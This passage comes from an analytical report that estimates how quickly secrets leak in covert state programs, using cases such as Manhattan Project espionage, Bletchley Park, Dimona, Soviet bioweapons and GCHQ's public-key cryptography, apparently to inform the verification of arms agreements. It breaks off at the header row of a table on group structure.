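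Few of these betrayals would have told the public anything. The 67 people who began after 1990 made 77 known attempts to pass on information, and only seven of those went to the press or the public. None did in the earlier groups. Nearly all the rest were penetrations or attempted penetrations, which do not necessarily lead to exposure.

### What the estimates measure

The per-person rates in the table differ by a factor of about 14,000. For forty people over ten years, secrecy is nearly certain at the lowest rate and exposure is probable at the highest. Most of the spread comes from different definitions of who knows the secret and what counts as giving it away.

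None of the rates applies directly to a covert state program. In the cartel and fraud cases, the state was trying to uncover the secret, whereas in a covert program it would use its police and courts to protect the secret. The other cases are more similar but have their own problems.

| What the rate measures | Rate | Risk for 40 people over 10 years | Why it does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
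| Cleared Americans who began spying after 1990 and were found out | 0.3 per million people a year | 0.01% | Covers any secret passed to anyone; omits undiscovered spies |
| Exposure of PRISM, per NSA employee | 4.1 per million a year | 0.16% | Most of those counted did not know the secret |
| Exposure of Tuskegee, per Public Health Service officer | 4.2 per million a year | 0.17% | Uses a later headcount for the whole service |
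| Exposure of the FBI laboratory, per forensic employee | 245 per million a year | 9% | Clock starts when the whistleblower was already complaining |
| Exposure of PRISM, if 300 people knew | 409 per million a year | 15% | The 300 is hypothetical |
| Exposure of the FBI laboratory, per hair analyst | 4,400 per million a year | 83% | The scandal went well beyond hair analysis |
| Indictment of an American price-fixing cartel | At most 13–17% of cartels a year | No per-person rate | Counts cartels, which outsiders can also report |
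| Capture of a firm in a European cartel | Under 20% of firms in most years | No per-person rate | Counts firms, which the authorities can raid |
| Detection of fraud at large American companies | About a third of all frauds | No yearly rate | Listed companies face auditors, short sellers and lawsuits |

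## The Manhattan Project: loose talk, spies and public silence

The Manhattan Project doesn't fit any row of that table, but enough is known about it to estimate a rate. Its leaders wanted to keep the bomb secret from the public, Congress and foreign governments, including the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. The public found out on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A few leaders of Congress found out in 1944, because the War Department needed more money. Soviet intelligence had sources in the project by early 1943.

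### Half a million workers, a few thousand who knew

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, cites a once-secret personnel report that gives a peak workforce of 125,310, slightly below the AI Frontiers figure of nearly 129,000. He explains that the peak is misleading because turnover was high. Construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, left at an average rate of 20% a month, and he estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. People who left still knew what they had learned, so if all of these workers had known about the bomb, N would have been closer to half a million than to 129,000.

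Manhattan Project workers generally did not know exactly what their own plant was making, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an American government history. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, officials gave workers at one plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Even at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, most residents did not know the project's goal, as Wellerstein notes in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013).

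Nobody seems to have counted the people who did know. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand employees at most. If half of them knew, along with about 2,000 scientists, plant managers, officers and officials elsewhere, the total is about 3,000, or 2% of the peak workforce. This is a guess, and the true number could easily be 1,000 or 10,000.

### Fifteen hundred leaks

From September 1943 onwards, counterintelligence agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information and corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* cites these figures from the project's official history and adds that most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent. The usual penalty was a reprimand and a reminder about the Espionage Act.

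None of these leaks exposed the project to the public. If each had carried even a one in 500 chance of doing so, there would have been only a 5% chance of all 1,500 coming to nothing. (The true chance per leak may have been higher without the agents, who presumably contained some of the leaks they found.)

One reason is that people who know little can't reveal much. Some cases started outside the project. In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed the authorities by preaching about the enormous energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

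Wellerstein considers the worst leak to be one by a newspaper columnist on holiday. On 13 March 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published John Raper's article about a guarded "mystery city" at Los Alamos. Raper named J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist in charge, and mentioned reports of huge explosions. He also repeated local theories that Oppenheimer was working on poison gas, or on a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. The article would have given a spy plenty to investigate, though readers could not tell from it that scientists there were designing an atomic bomb.

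General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, kept the story from spreading. Censors stopped *Time* magazine from running a related piece, and Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. If Germany or Japan noticed the article, they don't seem to have done much with it. Wellerstein attributes the project's secrecy partly to luck.

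Press censorship helped, although it was voluntary. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of eight elements, including uranium and plutonium. Groves had feared that the arrangement might do more harm than good, presumably because every editor could infer from such a list what the Army cared about. Later that year some Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service as saying that secret work was under way at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The censors got the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

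The Manhattan Project was less well hidden from the public than the newspapers' silence suggests. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. In peacetime, with a competitive press and no censor, such a rumour might well have reached print.

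### How Congress found out

Groves gave nobody access on the basis of rank alone, including members of Congress. This worked as long as he could use money that Congress had already given the War Department. But for the 1945 budget year the project needed at least $600 million, which was too much to hide. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June Stimson briefed four senators. All seven agreed to help, and they got the money approved while keeping the project secret from nearly all the other members.

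Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the committee that approved spending, was harder to satisfy. In late 1943, War Department officials talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge. In February 1945, after hearing rumours of extravagance and waste, he wanted more information before he would approve the next year's funds. Stimson promised him a visit to some of the sites and persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House. In May, Engel and four other members spent two days at Oak Ridge and left convinced that the money had been well spent.

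As far as the National Counterintelligence Center records, nobody had told Engel about a bomb. The spending made him suspicious, and a project with a few dozen staff would have given him much less reason to be.

### The Soviet sources

Counterintelligence agents caught some spies during the war. In October 1942, a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley to keep his job so he could learn about the laboratory's secret work. The member and other employees passed information to the party, which gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The FBI and the Army knew about this by February 1943. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and kept them under observation. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had obtained a good deal of technical information from another project laboratory by the time the FBI noticed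 him in April 1944.

By the end of 1944, five people now known to have been Soviet sources were working at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge. They are the first five in the table, and the other two worked on the British and Canadian side. The project's historians, writing that year, believed that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss, but the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* points out that they were mistaken.

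| Source | Access | Motive | What he passed on | How he was found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist at Los Alamos; had helped design an enrichment plant | Communist conviction | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb; uranium enrichment | Decrypted cables, 1949; confessed in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Communist; feared an American monopoly | Design of the plutonium bomb; uranium enrichment | Decrypted cables; public in 1995 |
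| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Communist; family ties | Part of the bomb's triggering mechanism | Named after Fuchs's courier was caught, 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Communist; family ties | Unknown | FBI informant, 1954–55; public in 2019 |
| George Koval | Army radiation monitor at Oak Ridge, then Dayton, Ohio | Trained Soviet officer | Production of polonium for the device that starts the chain reaction | FBI inquiry, mid-1950s; public in 2007 |
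| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Communist; wanted the knowledge shared | Uranium samples; reactor data | Soviet defector, 1945 |
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Communist sympathies | British plans for a bomb, 1941 | Confessed in 1964; public in 1979 |

Money was the most common motive among the American spies in Herbig's database, but it played little part in the Manhattan Project spying. Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets, and he argued that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviets would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build one.

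The West learned about most of the first five spies from the Soviet side, and none was discovered because a colleague on the project noticed his spying. In an effort known as Venona, American codebreakers worked for years on cables that Soviet intelligence had sent between 1940 and 1948. The cables used cover names, so investigators identified Fuchs by comparing what the cables revealed about one source with his background and movements. He confessed in early 1950. The FBI then caught Harry Gold, the courier who had collected his material, and Gold led them to Greenglass.

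Hall's name also appeared in the decrypted cables, but he refused to confess. The government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so it let him go. The public learned about him only when the government released the cables in 1995, more than forty years later. This is the disclosure dilemma that Harack and colleagues describe.

The FBI had the same problem with Seborer. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs his story from FBI files. Jack Childs, a senior American Communist, was secretly an FBI informant. In 1955 a party lawyer, Isidore Needleman, wrote Seborer's name on a piece of paper for Childs, added that Seborer had handed over the formula for the atomic bomb, and burned the paper. By then Seborer had been gone for four years. The FBI could not question people freely without making Needleman suspicious of Childs, so it used a worried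 relative's letter as a pretext for its inquiries. The codebreakers had missed Seborer because they never decrypted the message that described his group.

Koval worked for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which ran its sources separately from the KGB. Born in Iowa, he had moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, trained there and returned in 1940. The US Army then drafted him and, by luck for the GRU, sent him to Oak Ridge. He left the United States for good in 1948, before anyone was looking for him. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes Haynes saying that historians had known "next to nothing" about the GRU's operation against the project until this case. In 2007 a Russian military newspaper credited Koval with the recipe for the first Soviet bomb's initiator, the device that starts the chain reaction. The newspaper may have overstated his role, since he was receiving a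 posthumous medal at the time. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says that a report of his from February 1946 briefly described how polonium was made.

### A rate for people who knew

If an average of 3,000 people knew about the bomb during the two and a half years before Hiroshima, that makes 7,500 person-years. With five known sources in the American project, the penetration rate would be about 670 per million people a year, or one spy for every 1,500 person-years.

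The rate is very uncertain. Even if 7,500 is right, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of cases, given the five known, runs from 1.6 to 11.7. If the number of people who knew could also have been anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000, the rate could be anywhere from 65 to 4,700 per million. Forty people keeping a secret for ten years would face a 23% risk of penetration at the central rate, 3% at the lowest and 85% at the highest.

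Any undiscovered spies would raise the rate, and past discoveries suggest there could be some. In 1990 the public knew about only two of the five, Fuchs and Greenglass, so the same calculation would have given 270 per million. Hall's exposure in 1995 raised the rate by half, and the exposures of Koval and Seborer brought it to its present level. If five more remain undiscovered, the true rate is about 1,300 per million. The calculation also leaves out the Berkeley and Chicago sources, because it is unclear how many there were and how much they knew.

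But a list of spies can also include false entries. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers published memoirs describing another spy at Los Alamos, code-named Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that he never existed and that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

Treating 670 per million as a value of p has a further problem. The standard formula assumes that people start out loyal and face a small, constant risk of giving the secret away, but Fuchs was already spying in Britain before he came to America, and Koval was a Soviet officer when the Army drafted him. Their cases reflect the chance of letting a spy in, which depends on how many people a project hires and how well it checks them, and much less on how long they stay. Excluding both men leaves a rate of at most 400 per million a year for people who began spying after they joined.

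All these figures are far above the rate for cleared Americans after 1990, about 0.3 per million. Part of the gap comes from counting only people who knew the central secret, instead of everyone with a clearance. The rest is probably due to conditions at the time, when communism had many followers among educated people, the Soviet Union was an ally with a large official staff in the United States, and no other secret was worth as much effort to steal.

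### What compartmentalisation protected

Groves thought compartmentalisation was the heart of security. The project split up the blueprints of its plants, avoided having equipment made and assembled in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. This kept N small even though the workforce was very large. It also protected the secret from the public, and for a while from Congress, because almost no one who gossiped about the project could explain it.

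Compartmentalization was much less useful against the Soviet Union. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, explains in *Oscar Seborer* that technicians there received only the information they needed, while scientific staff had broader access. Fuchs could attend meetings between divisions, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. The exchange of ideas that helped the scientists solve problems also helped him spy. The policy therefore gave the least protection at the laboratory with the most valuable secrets.

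Compartmentalization did limit what the technicians could give away. The *New York Times* claimed in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr disagrees, because Seborer worked on the electronics that fired the detonators and would have had trouble getting records from other divisions. He rates Seborer's access as about as valuable as Greenglass's, and both as minor compared with Fuchs's.

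Another weakness is that some jobs require access to many compartments, and a project can't easily do without them. The Manhattan Project gave Koval, a Soviet officer, free access to Oak Ridge and then to the Dayton laboratory because someone had to measure radiation everywhere.

The policy also slowed the work, though nobody knows by how much. Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, told Congress that without it the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Another physicist, Edward Condon, quit Los Alamos after a month, largely because of the policy. James Franck, who also disliked it, conceded after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but he thought it had wasted a lot of talent and time.

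### Do large projects leak?

People draw opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. Some conclude that a government can keep an enormous secret, because over 100,000 people built the bomb and the newspapers never found out. Others conclude that large projects always leak, because Stalin had the plans.

The public silence is weaker evidence for the first lesson than it looks. Zero exposures in 7,500 person-years are compatible with a p of up to 400 per million a year. At that upper limit, forty people would have a 15% risk of exposure over ten years. Counting the whole payroll changes little, because even if it had stayed at its peak of 125,310 for two years, Grimes's lowest p would have given the secret a 36% chance of surviving. The government also chose when to end the silence, after less than three years and during a war that most of the staff wanted to win. A program that breaks a treaty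 in peacetime would have to last longer, and some of its staff might think it should not exist.

The second lesson is right about leaks, but the relevant size is the number of people who know the secret. The 1,500 cases of loose talk came from a huge workforce and exposed nothing, while a handful of the few thousand people who knew the secret did the damage. Had only forty people needed to know it over the same two and a half years, the central rate would imply a 6% chance of at least one spy among them, or 12% if half the spies are still unknown.

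The Soviet Union is the closest parallel here to the verifier of an arms agreement, because it was actively looking and knew what to look for. It also had to decide whether to believe its sources. Receiving the design of the plutonium bomb from both Fuchs and Hall helped to convince it that the FBI had not planted a fake. A verifier's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to prove that a forbidden program exists, not learn how to copy it. Greenglass knew little about how the bomb worked, but he smuggled out a piece of its triggering mechanism. Hardware like that could be more useful to a verifier than the physics Fuchs supplied.

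## What exposed other secret programs, large and small

The Manhattan Project alone cannot show whether a program's size affects its secrecy, so the table below compares ten programs of different sizes, including some that stayed secret for a long time. They range from a piece of mathematics at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to the Soviet Union's biological weapons program. Outsiders with a special interest, usually foreign governments, often found out years before the public, so the table shows how long after the program's start each group found out.

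| Program and start | People employed | People who knew | Who found out first, and how | Years until then | Years until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, about 1972 | Tens of thousands | Probably thousands | Britain, from a defector, 1989 | 17 | 20 |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park, 1939 | About 10,000 in late 1944 | Perhaps a few thousand | Soviet Union, from a spy on the staff, about 1942 | 3 | 35 |
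| Iraqi nuclear weapons, about 1982 | Several thousand | Not known | United States and UN inspectors, from a defector and inspections, 1991 | 9 | 9 |
| Iraqi biological weapons, about 1985 | Not known | Not known | UN inspectors, from suppliers' records, 1995 | 10 | 10 |
| Israel's Dimona site, 1958 | About 2,700 in the 1980s | About 150 in the plutonium plant | United States, from aerial photographs, 1960 | 2 for the reactor, about 10 for the weapons | 2 for the reactor, 28 for the plutonium plant |
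| South African bomb, 1974 | About 1,000 in all, 300–400 at the peak | Roughly 100–300 in the 1980s | Soviet Union, from a satellite, 1977 | 3 | 3 for the test site, 19 for the bombs |
| Iranian enrichment at Natanz, about 2000 | Not known | Not known | An exile group or a foreign intelligence service, 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| Iranian enrichment at Fordow, about 2006 | Not known | Not known | American, British and French intelligence, by 2009 | 3 at most | 3 |
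| Syrian reactor, about 2001 | Not known | Not known | Israel, reportedly from an official's computer, 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1970 | 3 inventors | Probably dozens | An American cryptographer, after a remark by an allied spy chief, by 1982 | 12 | 27 |

Several entries in the table are rough, especially the numbers of people who knew, but they give little support to the idea that larger programs are exposed sooner. The Soviet program was the largest, and foreign governments took about 17 years to learn its true scale. South Africa's program never employed more than about 400 people at once, and the Soviet Union detected it after three years.

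### Shafts, reactors and purchase orders

In the early 1970s, only three engineers worked on the ballistics and the theory of implosion for South Africa's nuclear bomb, according to David Albright's 1994 history for the Institute for Science and International Security. A small team then developed parts of the bomb at a state explosives laboratory whose managers probably did not know what the team was working on.

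But South Africa also wanted somewhere to test a bomb, and by 1977 it had dug two shafts in the Kalahari desert, one of them 385 metres deep. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) records that a Soviet satellite found the site on 30 July. Another satellite made four more passes on 6 August, and Moscow told Washington at once. By the end of August, the *Washington Post* had quoted an American official who was 99% certain that South Africa was preparing an atomic test. South Africa abandoned the site but continued to build bombs.

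The satellite may not have exposed the program on its own. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval commander and Soviet spy, told Albright that Moscow had already presented evidence of the program to Washington in 1976, though he had heard this second-hand from a Russian. But governments would generally rather credit a satellite than reveal a spy, so public accounts of their discoveries probably understate the role of human sources.

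The program hid its later buildings better. From 1981 its staff made bombs in a plain building deep inside a vehicle-testing site, behind an embankment and a turn-off marked "Workshop". Managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof in case a foreign intelligence service noticed it. In 1988, to inspect one of the old shafts, the program built a shed over it, held target practice nearby as a cover, and carted away the water pumped out of it, because a wet patch in the desert might have revealed the work. Some precautions attracted attention. During the program's dismantling, staff moved uranium by night, and the military guards along the road made the neighbours curious, so the guards were withdrawn.

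How easily a plant can be detected depends on its technology. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* calculates that a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year emits roughly 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and satellites can detect this heat in infrared. A centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for ten bombs would fit into 10,000 square metres and use about 300 kilowatts, like many large commercial buildings. Roughly 430 H100 chips draw the same power, before cooling.

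American analysts identified the reactor at Dimona from spy-plane photographs within about two years. Syria's reactor stayed secret longer because the Syrians enclosed it in a plain, box-shaped building in a remote valley, with no visible defences. American satellites had photographed the building, but nobody understood what it was. Israel reportedly found out by copying photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. It bombed the site in September 2007.

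Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear materials, regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, but it saw only the materials Iraq had declared and missed a great deal. After the war, an Iraqi defector described large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying the machines away.

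Iraq kept its biological weapons program secret through four more years of inspections, but its imports exposed it. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and handed over a large collection of documents.

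### What the insiders did

The National Academies consider a human source the surest way to find a hidden stock of bombs. They expect human sources to be even more useful for finding a hidden factory, because many more people would know about it. Even a state with experience of nuclear weapons would need at least several hundred people to produce them in secret, and one leak or defection might be enough to expose the work. This is the standard argument that larger programs are harder to keep secret, but the historical record only partly supports it.

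It fits the Soviet case best. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Nearly 50 institutes and factories took part under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, ostensibly a pharmaceutical organisation, which employed several thousand scientists and technicians on potential weapons, according to Wright's (2001) obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*. Estimates for the whole program run to tens of thousands of people, including support staff.

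Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons program since at least 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The program he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

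So a very large program did produce an insider who talked, but it took about 17 years. If even 2,000 people knew what the work was for, that is one such defector in 34,000 person-years, or about 29 per million people a year. One reason so few spoke may be that the staff did not think of themselves as the ones cheating. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg held with former weapons scientists. All of them had been required to attend KGB briefings which claimed that the United States was secretly developing such weapons too. Some of the scientists found this crude, but they had no easy way to check it.

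Compartmentalisation worked unevenly. Biopreparat's managers were not senior enough to know about top-level decisions, though they learned of some from military scientists at work or over a drink. On the military side, Zilinskas writes, none of the officers and officials who ran the program has ever talked about it, except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Nearly everything outsiders know comes from the civilian side.

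Bletchley Park, the British centre that read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, is evidence that thousands of people can keep a secret. *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations* (Grey and Sturdy, 2006) traces its growth from fewer than 200 employees in 1939 to around 10,000 by the end of 1944. The secret effectively lasted until 1974.

*Security at Bletchley Park* (2022), a historian's blog post, credits training more than the fence for keeping Bletchley Park's secret. In a 1943 exercise, the Home Guard removed a whole section of the fence with a spanner. Staff lent one another their passes, waved them at the guards and left classified papers in cupboards that anyone could reach into even when they were locked. From 1942, new arrivals heard a lecture within days, adapted to how much they needed to know. The security officer, Henry Hayward, taught them how to answer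 ordinary questions without seeming mysterious. He also occasionally had all letters leaving the area opened for a week or so. Each check found a few careless letters but never a serious breach.

Compartmentalisation also made N much smaller than the number of staff. *From Bletchley Park to NICE* (Lamont, 2012), a review of Grey's later work, reports that many or most of the staff never knew that Britain had broken Enigma. It also retells Grey's story of a couple who had both worked at Bletchley and did not tell each other for thirty years.

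The eventual disclosure came from senior insiders. In 1972 John Masterman, who had helped run Britain's double agents, published his official history of them in the United States, out of reach of the British secrecy law. It never mentioned the codebreaking, but a careful reader could have guessed that something of the kind was involved. Two years later F. W. Winterbotham, who had sworn wartime recruits to lifelong silence, published *The Ultra Secret*. John Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that the book took the public and professional historians completely by surprise.

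Senior people were responsible for a surprising number of these disclosures. In 1938 Marshal Voroshilov, the Soviet defence chief, announced that his country was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy did so first. This horrified his colleagues, because the official line was that only capitalists had them. Replacing technicians with automation would not remove this source of leaks, because a program still needs people to give the orders.

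Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona and one of about 150 people with access to the underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. He took dozens of photographs inside, lost his job in 1985 and gave his story to the *Sunday Times*, which published it in October 1986. If 150 people had known about the plant for twenty years, that would be one public exposure in 3,000 person-years, or about 330 per million people a year. The true rate is lower, because former employees like Vanunu should count too. If 2,000 people knew that Britain had broken Enigma, Winterbotham's book was the first clear exposure in about 60,000 person-years, or 17 per million a year. For a secret known to forty people for ten years, the risk of exposure would be 12% at the Dimona rate and less than 1% at the Enigma rate.

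With one event in each case, chance could explain much of that gap. But the secrets also differed in kind. Bletchley's staff kept quiet about work they were proud of, in a war their country had won, while Vanunu had come to oppose his country's nuclear weapons.

No member of South Africa's weapons staff is known to have exposed the program, but one program of this size is little evidence that leaks are rare. The workforce grew from about 100 in the early 1980s to 300 in 1989, which makes roughly 1,600 person-years. Zero exposures in that time are compatible with a p of up to 0.19% a year, at which a group of forty would have a 53% chance of being exposed within ten years.

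### The secret with three inventors

The smallest group in this section worked at GCHQ, and its size should have made its secret the easiest to keep. In January 1970 James Ellis described what people now call public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message to you with a key you publish, but only you can decrypt it, with a key you keep private. His colleagues could not make it work. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, solved the problem in 1973, more or less overnight. He used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Malcolm Williamson found another method soon afterwards.

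Only three people made the discoveries, but more knew of them. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that his mentor had explained the problem to him, that others at GCHQ had tried and failed to solve it, and that the agency shared his solution with its intelligence allies. The American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman then found the same idea independently and published it in 1976. In October of that year, an NSA official concluded in a memo that the technique was no longer secret. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history by Bomgardner, describes the gloom that followed.

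GCHQ did not officially say who had first invented public-key cryptography until December 1997, but Diffie had a good idea much sooner. According to Duncan Campbell's *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999), he started looking into it after Bobby Inman, a former head of the NSA, claimed in the early 1980s that the agency had discovered the method years before. By September 1982 Diffie had tracked down Ellis, taken him to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent it. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it.

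Counting this as 27 years of successful secrecy is therefore generous. The documents stayed hidden, but after about twelve years the most interested outsider knew whom to ask, and Cocks says academics had been asking him awkward questions long before 1997. The hint came from the head of an allied agency, who would not be included in any headcount of the project. As far as anyone knows, none of the three inventors gave the secret away.

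Rediscovery can make a secret method worthless, but it would not expose a covert program because it doesn't reveal that anyone already had the method. The quality of a small closed group's work also suffers. In one of his papers, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. A university researcher could have asked anyone in the world. GCHQ decided that the method was too expensive to use and did not pursue it.

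### Who knew before the public did

Foreign governments often kept the secrets they discovered to themselves. John Cairncross, who had earlier passed on Britain's plans for an atomic bomb, was a Soviet source at Bletchley from about 1942. According to Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*, KGB archives credit him with 5,832 documents between 1941 and 1945, not all of them from Bletchley. Moscow distrusted most of this material until 1943. Williams, a historian at the Open University, points out that Moscow told nobody whatever it learned about the codebreaking, and the British public found out about Bletchley some thirty years after Stalin did.

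The United States concluded by the late 1960s that Israel probably had nuclear weapons, but kept quiet about it. American scientists had been visiting Dimona since 1961 without finding the plutonium plant, whose entrances the Israelis had hidden behind false walls. After Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons program, Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private instead of accusing the Soviet Union publicly. The Russian government did not admit to the program until 1992. The United States, Britain and France watched Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, for some time before they announced it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, presumably because it had realised that the three governments knew.

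International bodies also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. When IAEA inspectors reached South Africa in 1991, after it had secretly dismantled its bombs, a large stock of weapons-grade uranium made them suspicious. Western intelligence also told them about an empty building where the program had once tested a bomb core. But the agency's rules forbade it to share what it learned with the public. Some details still reached the press, the African National Congress campaigned for disclosure, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program to parliament in March 1993.

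Sometimes it remains unclear how a secret program was exposed. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz nuclear site at a press conference in August 2002. Some people think the group's own sources inside Iran had found the site, and others think a foreign intelligence service had passed it the information, so it is hard to say whether Natanz counts as a leak by an insider.

### Curveball

Insiders can also be wrong, or lie. In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories where Iraq was making biological weapons. The Germans passed about a hundred reports to the Americans, who gave him the code name Curveball but could not question him.

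Al-Janabi's story was plausible because he had the right training, had worked at the site he described, gave many technical details, and explained why inspectors had found nothing. It became the main basis for the American claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, which Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The laboratories did not exist, and al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made them up to bring down Saddam Hussein.

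There had been ways to check al-Janabi's story. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at a place where satellite images showed a wall, which analysts explained away as a possible Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found no sign of biological weapons, but the invasion began the next month. Other sources had seemed to confirm the story. American military intelligence had already labelled one of them a fabricator, but the people preparing Powell's speech never learned of this.

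Hussein Kamel got much less attention, though his account was essentially right. When he defected in 1995, he told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War. But he had spent years hiding those weapons, and governments that expected Iraq to cheat found it easy to believe his account of Iraq's past weapons programs and to doubt that the weapons were gone.

Genuine informants become rarer as a program shrinks, but false ones don't, because they need no program. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and a 5% chance that a false informant will come forward whether or not it is. If a real program is large enough to have a 20% chance of producing a genuine informant, a report raises the verifier's estimate to about 35%. If the program is so small that this chance is only 2%, the same report raises the estimate to about 13%. So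 even if one of forty people does speak, the verifier has less reason to believe the report than it would with a larger program, unless the informant brings evidence a liar could not have, such as an address that proves correct or a piece of hardware.

### Why size may matter more than the table suggests

As South Africa's uranium enrichment program grew, so many people and organisations learned about it that by 1970 the government decided it could no longer hide the work, and announced it. The government kept the military purpose secret and said that the enrichment was for commercial use.

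The table could also fail to show a strong effect of size because, like Grimes's three scandals, it contains only secrets that came out. If small programs are easier to hide, they are the most likely to be missing, and the few that appear will not have lasted much longer than large ones.

Suppose there were twenty large programs, each with a 90% chance of exposure within ten years, and twenty small ones, each with a 10% chance. The large programs' hazard of exposure would be about 22 times that of the small ones. After ten years, a historian would know of about eighteen large programs and two small ones. The exposed large programs would have lasted an average of 3.2 years before exposure, and the exposed small ones 4.9 years. Anyone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that size hardly matters.

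The ten programs also differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Bletchley had wartime censorship and a staff who believed in the work, Iraq had inspectors all over the country after losing a war, and only a few curious academics were looking for GCHQ's mathematics. Six of the ten were nuclear, and nuclear programs need reactors, enrichment plants or test sites, which can reveal even a small team. The weak relation between size and exposure in the table is therefore poor evidence that a small team with few physical facilities would be found as quickly as a large one. GCHQ's is the only such team in the table, and the outsider who tracked it down was looking for an idea he had already published.

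## How selection and group structure change the leak rate

Comparing programs by size, or multiplying N by a single p, ignores how their members were chosen and how closely they work together. In the hypothetical hospital case, the thirty people who know what the chips are for were chosen because they were needed and trusted. They also work much more closely together than thirty people scattered through a company of 5,000. Careful selection lowers the risk of a leak, while close contact can raise or lower it.

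### Thirty people out of 5,000

When people have different leak rates, the hazard is the sum of those rates. Suppose that 99% of a program's 5,000 staff each have a rate of 10⁻⁵ a year and the other 1% each have a rate of 10⁻². The 4,950 reliable people add about 0.05 a year and the 50 risky ones add 0.5, so the hazard is about 0.55 a year, and the risky 1% account for 91% of it.

Now suppose that only thirty of these people need to know the secret.

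| Who knows | Hazard per year | Risk of exposure over 10 years |
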